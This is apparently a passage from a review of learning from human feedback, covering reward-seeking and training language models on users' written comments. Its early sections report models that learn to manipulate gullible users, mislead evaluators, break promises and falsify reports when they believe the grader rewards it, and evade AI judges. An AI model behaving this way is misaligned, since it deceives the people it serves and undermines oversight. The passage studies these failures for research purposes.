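Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be exploitable. Their descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the model had unusually clear clues about whom to target. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group with a systematic error, but it doesn't show how many real users could be exploited this way. Both studies used models that are very weak by current standards, so they are better evidence of the incentive than of what current models do.

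### Whether a model is working for its grader

A model that gives approved answers may have learned either to do the task or to work out what the grader wants. The two are hard to distinguish in training because a good grader rewards both equally. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and describe it more fully in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The research was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their grader is a program, not a person.

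They gave a model false beliefs about what its grader liked, then observed whether its behaviour changed. They did this by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test. The documents never showed an AI model acting on the preference, so the model could not just copy that behaviour from them.

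A model that believes its grader likes one style of code may use that style because it assumes users like it too. To rule this out, the researchers made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs:

1. One copy learned that the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B.
2. The other learned that the grader preferred style B and users preferred style A.
3. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used style A.

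If the first copy uses style A more often than the second, the model is favoring its grader's preference. The researchers repeated this test with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented European law as a control.

#### What they found

The main subjects were four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, though the increase was uncertain in some tests. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

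The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

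The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed otherwise. A developer whose grader rewarded honesty might therefore conclude that more training had made the model more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. It usually identified whether they had trained a model to please the grader, users or leadership, but it did less well with the one trained to please users. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, another AI safety group. For one style of code, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

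The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on invented documents could also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. And because the grader was a program, the study does not show that a model trained on people's approval would come to aim at that approval. But a reward model is also a program that scores answers, so there is no obvious reason why training with one would avoid the problem.

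### Giving evaluators more information

In the software example, the problem disappears if the user can see the hidden errors, because the user would then value hiding them at 3 and showing them at 3.5. Full information is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations from people who see everything with many from people who don't. They also suggest letting evaluators question the model about what it did, but nobody yet knew how to ensure its answers were truthful.

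Giving evaluators more time may not be enough on its own. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model in Wen and colleagues' study had no time limit, yet this model led to the largest rise in wrong verdicts. There is some evidence that expertise helps. In the GPT-4o episode, a few experienced testers noticed a problem that users' ratings had not revealed, although this is a single case and their warning was vague.

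Better evaluators also do little about a model that aims for its grader's approval. Such a model will behave well as long as it expects a competent grader to check its work, but Højmark and colleagues worry about what it will do when it doesn't expect one.

### Help from other AI models

An AI model can read a whole log or check every conversation, which no person has time to do. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judges did not catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so those scores would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

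Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people. An AI assistant is therefore most useful if its mistakes differ from the evaluator's, and a developer can't establish that by testing it only on planted errors.

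### Modelling the evaluator's errors

The alternative is to accept that evaluators make mistakes and correct for those mistakes. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. They added a second example, in which the assistant installs the NumPy package. A successful installation normally produces no message, and the user dislikes the long log that would prove it worked.

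| Situation | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90% | Tries CUDA and shows errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, trust 90% | Doesn't try to install it | Installs it quietly (best) |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, trust 10% | Installs it with a long log | Installs it quietly (best) |

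Modelling the user's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. The user's feedback reveals only an average value for the two kinds of success, so the learner can wrongly conclude that success with the messages off is far more valuable. The same ambiguity existed in the second case, where Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success to luck.

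A designer would know the user's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that no such ambiguity remains. The first CUDA case illustrates this if the learner already knows what stopping and succeeding are worth. The user values a missing message at −2, so a designer who assumes a suspicion of q infers that a hidden failure is worth 1 − 3/q. With the correct q of 0.5, this is −5. With 0.55 it is about −4.5, which is still worse than the −4 for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to leave errors visible. With 0.7 it is about −3.3, and the assistant hides errors again.

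Here a poor error model is no worse than none, but in other settings it can be worse. In Loftin and colleagues' simulations, misreading a teacher's silence did more harm than ignoring it. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a wrong model of a person can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

A learner can still behave badly even with a correct error model. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which several reward functions fit the feedback perfectly, and some of them lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would. They suggest that the learner should act conservatively, choosing behaviour that is acceptable under every reward function it cannot rule out, but they leave the design of such a learner to future work.

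## 2022 to 2026: written feedback as a training signal for language models

A thumbs-down or a rating of 1 out of 5 shows only that someone disliked an answer, while a written comment can also explain why. Suppose a person asks a language model how to clear old accounts out of a database, and the model replies with a command that deletes every account. The comment "you left out the condition that limits this to inactive accounts" identifies the mistake and implies the correction.

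Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this extra detail helps. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert errors like this one into answers to 500 hard questions. Gemini also wrote three comments on each error: one explained how to fix it, one described it, and one said only that the answer was wrong. Two models then tried to correct the answers.

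| Comment | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved when it was told that an answer was wrong, and improved about three times as much when it was told how to fix it. Neither model learned anything lasting from these comments, so the next person to ask about old accounts could get the same dangerous command. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model on comments until it no longer needs them.

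### Training on the rewritten answer

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed an early approach in 2022 and 2023, which has these steps:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A teacher comments on the answer.
3. The model sees the prompt, its answer and the comment, and rewrites the answer.
4. If the rewrite is better than the original, the developer trains the model to produce it from the prompt alone.

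This converts an evaluation into something like a demonstration, although the teacher never has to write a good answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of this approach in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, which is that failed rewrites contribute nothing. The model sees only examples of what to do, so it never learns what to avoid.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training on rewrites with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On competition mathematics problems from 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 28% before training, 42% after training on rewrites and 55% after GRPO, which used only the correctness of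 each final answer as feedback. Whether comments work better than scores therefore depends on how the training uses them.

### Making the corrected behaviour the default

In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher. It is trained to behave without a written comment as it does when the comment is in its context.

Song and colleagues' version also has the model rewrite its answer, but it scores every rewrite and learns from the bad ones too. It compares each rewrite's score with the average score of the model's first attempts. Suppose 2 out of 8 first attempts are correct, and all 8 are correct after comments. GRPO would compare the rewrites with each other, so each would score 1 against an average of 1, and the model would learn nothing. Compared with the first attempts' average of 0.25, each correct rewrite instead counts as 0.75 better, and a failed one would count as 0.25 worse.

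The rewrites come from a model that has seen the comment, so they are not typical of what it would write without one. The standard correction weights each rewrite by its probability without the comment divided by its probability with it. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so it can become tiny for a long answer. If each token in a 500-token answer is 2% less likely without the comment, the weight is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that such weights made training unstable, and got better results by leaving them out and accepting some bias.

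Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrite and the score. Their method rereads the original answer and calculates, for each token,

A = log [π(token | prompt, comment, answer so far) / π(token | prompt, answer so far)]

Training reinforces tokens that the comment makes more likely (positive A) and discourages tokens that it makes less likely (negative A).

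In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.8 and the comma after it a probability of 0.6. Given the complaint, these might become 0.9 and 0.03. A is then about +0.1 for "YES" and −3.0 for the comma, so the model learns to stop after the first word. Ordinary RLHF would give the whole answer one low reward, including the first word, which was fine.

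Kleine Buening and colleagues call A an advantage. Like the advantage in COACH, it shrinks as the learner improves. Once the model answers as it would have after reading the comment, the two probabilities are equal and the update stops.

Similar methods train agents on the responses they get from software. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO with an eighth of the practice runs. However, these responses record only what happened, and *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) notes that they do not specify a better action.

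### Predicting the comment

Song and colleagues' second method trains the model to predict what the teacher will write. The model sees a question and its own answer, and training lowers

−log p(comment | question, answer)

which is small when the model gives the actual comment a high probability. The model practises this alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

TAMER also learned to predict the teacher's evaluations, but it used the predictions to choose actions. Here the benefit is less direct. The same network answers questions and predicts comments, so what it learns about mistakes from one task can improve the other. This helps most when the model almost never succeeds. On one of Song and colleagues' puzzles, the untrained model was right 0.1% of the time, so with scores alone it would be rewarded about once in 1,000 attempts, while every failure could receive a comment. Song and colleagues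 support this explanation with a proof, though it covers only a simplified model early in training.

The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did on its first attempt, with no comment available. "Comments in conversation" means ordinary reinforcement learning in which the model could read a comment and try again during training.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Comments in conversation | Self-distillation | Comment prediction |
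|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Letting the model read comments during training usually did little to improve its first attempts, because it learned to use comments but not to answer well without them. Both new methods did better, by a wide margin on the logic puzzles and a small one in mathematics. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the comments with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the comments mattered.

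However, all of these comments came from a Qwen model rather than from people. The model has 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner. The results show what a learner can gain from a much more capable critic that never gets tired, and part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. An ordinary user's comments could help much less.

A model that can predict comments can also comment on its own answers. Song and colleagues had their trained model do this for up to five rounds, revising its answer each time. Its answers improved more than those of models trained without comment prediction, but most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

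### Pooling comments to find a first success

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer fails, because no answer is better than the average. Huang and colleagues use comments to get past this point. Their method, GOLF, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a judge scores and comments on each.
2. The program puts all the failed answers and their comments into one prompt.
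3. The model uses this prompt to write a group of new answers.
4. If the original answers almost all failed, the program replaces one of the failures with a successful new answer.
5. The model learns from the resulting group, and also practises rewriting.

If all 8 original answers score 0, none differs from the average, so there is nothing to learn. Replacing one with a successful rewrite that scores 1 raises the average to 0.125. The rewrite is then 0.875 above average, and each remaining answer is 0.125 below it.

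Pooling helps because attempts fail in different ways, and one may contain a step that another lacks. In open-ended tasks such as conversation and creative writing, leaving out the comments lowered the average score by 18.9%, and leaving out the other attempts lowered it by 12.2%. In mathematics, the other attempts mattered slightly more than the comments.

The benefit depended heavily on the model being trained. GOLF raised a Llama model's average score across the open-ended benchmarks to 50.2, compared with 40.9 for the best alternative. Qwen3-8B, which started out much stronger, reached 69.3 with GOLF and 67.1 with the best alternative. Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF learned about 2.2 times as efficiently as training on scores alone, but they measured efficiency in training steps, which doesn't account for the extra group of answers GOLF has to generate.

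The same 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the comments for the open-ended tasks. For the mathematics problems, the critic had access to the correct answers, an advantage few human teachers have. People also write differently from models. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained as assistants imitate users poorly, and that better assistants are worse at it. Real users put in partial effort and refine their requests as they go. With a more realistic simulated user, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

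### Learning from users' follow-up messages

Users already write a great deal of feedback without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o sort the users' messages:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
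| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
| The same request repeated | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. Praise was rare, unlike in Sophie's Kitchen. This may be because Sophie's teachers were there to teach, whereas a satisfied ChatGPT user can just leave.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels for every user message in 109 conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. The human annotators agreed with each other fairly well, so the categories were not the main cause of the model's errors.

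#### Telling a complaint from a change of mind

Even genuine feedback may not show that the first answer was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first request with a vegan recipe would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta.

Gemini 3 Flash filtered out such cases by classifying whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%. More than half of the apparent corrections therefore reflected personal taste or circumstance, or were otherwise unsuitable for general training.

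Jin and colleagues kept personal preferences but linked them to the user who held them. They had a model summarise each user's past conversations, then trained the learner to prefer the rewritten answer when given that summary. The learner can then associate vegan recipes with users who want them. This wouldn't help with a user who has never mentioned being vegan.

#### How noisy the signal proved

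Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one from the original request alone and the other in light of the complaint. The team then trained two small models on each set of replacements. The table shows the results for WildChat conversations on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

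| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers written from scratch | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers using the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved performance on short questions but reduced it on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, whether or not the complaints were used.

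Jin and colleagues got better results from a similar comparison. In an automated test based on real users' conversations, their learner's answers beat ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time after training on rewrites that used the feedback, and 46.3% after training on rewrites from scratch. On standard benchmarks, the advantage was about one point on one measure and 7.5 points on another, but the 7.5-point advantage almost disappeared after correcting for answer length. The gains also depended on a reward model that discarded poor rewrites. Training on feedback added 23.4 points in the user-based test with this filter, but only 2.5 without it.

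Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with harmful requests it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore weaken its safeguards.

#### Whether the judges missed real corrections

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is more useful than these studies suggest, because the AI judges that compare answers do not detect the improvement. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Yet a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually preferred the revisions made without feedback.

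The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the one made without feedback did not. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the one that fixed the problem 55% of the time when the researchers had planted the error, and 34% of the time in real conversations. Revisions made without feedback tended to change the style more, which seemed to make the judge more likely to choose them.

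The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong, but that from real conversations is much weaker, because another AI model labelled which problems had been fixed, and its labels agreed only slightly with a human annotator's (kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, filters like Jin and colleagues' might discard some of the most valuable corrections along with the bad ones.

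#### Training on conversations without sorting them

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply their formula to whatever the user wrote next, without classifying the message first. They rely on irrelevant content having little effect on the model. In one example, a model drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 × 4. The new question barely changes the probability of any word in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

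They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, then on 14,000 chosen at random.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

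The gains are modest, but the method needed no ratings, reward model or rewritten answers. Older ChatGPT models had written the answers in these conversations. Training a smaller Qwen model to imitate those answers roughly halved its AlpacaEval score, so the improvement came from the users' reactions.

The method also adapted to individual users. After 50 messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 messages, the model soon adapted to the new preference. One model both played the user and judged the results, whereas Cobot's developers, who had struggled with changing tastes in 2000, worked with real users.

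### Vague commands paired with demonstrations

Written feedback can be ambiguous in the same ways as earlier advice, for example by omitting what it refers to. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured how well a language model could resolve this ambiguity with help from a demonstration. A robot arm had to carry a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The commands were incomplete, such as "Stay away", which omits the object, or "Table", which omits what to do about it.

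GPT-5 received the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the shortest path passes over the laptop and the demonstration curves around it, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-5's suggestions included the intended command 76.4% of the time.

A second model, GPT-4o, then listed which of the robot's 19 inputs were relevant to the command. Precision is the share of the inputs it listed that were actually relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant inputs that it listed.

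| Command | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

GPT-4o listed too many inputs when the command was vague. Clarifying the command removed many irrelevant inputs but also a few relevant ones, presumably because GPT-5 sometimes guessed wrong.

The harm from these mistakes depended on how the learner used the list. A learner that deleted every unlisted input performed poorly, because a mistake removed information that no number of demonstrations could restore. Hwang and colleagues' method keeps all the inputs but adds a penalty if the predicted reward changes when an unlisted input changes. The learner can still use an unlisted input, despite the penalty, when the demonstrations show that it matters. On average, a method that used language without such a list needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations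 to perform as well as Hwang and colleagues' method.

The test of vague commands covered only six preferences, and a program generated the commands. The researchers trained the learner on the most accurate of GPT-5's five rounds of clarification, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The approach also requires someone who can demonstrate the task.

### Reasons attached to comparisons

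A teacher can resolve an ambiguous comparison by giving a reason, without demonstrating the task. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. In every comparison, the big box is red and the small one is blue. The person always prefers the big box, but the reward model may learn to prefer red.

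ReCouPLe lets a person choosing between two clips add a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". It represents each clip and each reason as a list of numbers, and splits each clip's predicted reward into a part in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In one version, training also pushes the two clips' remainders to be equal.

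Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for being large and 2 for being red. It correctly scores a large red box above a small blue one, by 4 points to 0, but gives a large blue box and a small red one 2 points each. With ReCouPLe, the points for colour are part of the remainder, so training pushes them towards zero. If they reach zero, the large blue box scores 2 points and the small red one scores 0.

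The researchers trained reward models on two tasks with cubes and then swapped the colours. When the models learned from camera images, accuracy on the picking task was 17% without reasons and 71% with them. The 17% is far below chance, which shows that the model had learned to judge by colour. When the models received the robot's numerical data instead, adding reasons raised accuracy from 60% to 82%, and accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Rewording the reason in 16 ways did not hurt performance.

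A program generated all the choices and reasons in these simulations, and its reasons were always relevant. People may give a plausible reason that did not determine their choice, or give only one of several reasons that did. ReCouPLe would then force the reward model to fit the choice using the wrong feature, and consistently misleading reasons would produce a systematic error.

### The language model as interpreter

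Advise, SABL and the learner from Sumers and colleagues use explicit assumptions about how teachers behave. In the newer methods, a language model takes the comment as input, and the resulting change in its behaviour serves as the interpretation. This handles a much wider range of comments, but the assumptions about the teacher are now implicit in the model.

Self-distillation relies on the model behaving better after reading a comment than before, which can fail if the teacher is wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers that 17 × 6 is 102, and a user insists that it is 112. If the model tends to give way to users, the comment makes 112 more likely, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' method would then train the model to give that answer even without the comment. Song and colleagues' method is partly protected because a program checks the revised answer and would give 112 a score of zero,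 but most real conversations have no such check.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish helpful users from those trying to corrupt the model. They suggest guiding how the model interprets a user's message by adding principles to the prompt that presents it. A designer could use this prompt to tell the model how much to trust the user, much as Griffith and colleagues did with a single number, but Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test this.

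A model may also misread a correct comment. A model that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again, so these errors are unlikely to average out. Models also differ in how well they read comments. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on general requests but made it slightly worse at mathematics and coding. They attribute the decline to smaller models using the signal less reliably.

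Having another AI model check the interpretation may not solve this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one. It was right 88% of the time for errors it could fix alone, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with a person's comment.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method at least lets a developer spot individual misreadings by checking which words a comment has reinforced or discouraged. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, for instance, the words the request discouraged most included "Hey" and "Quick".
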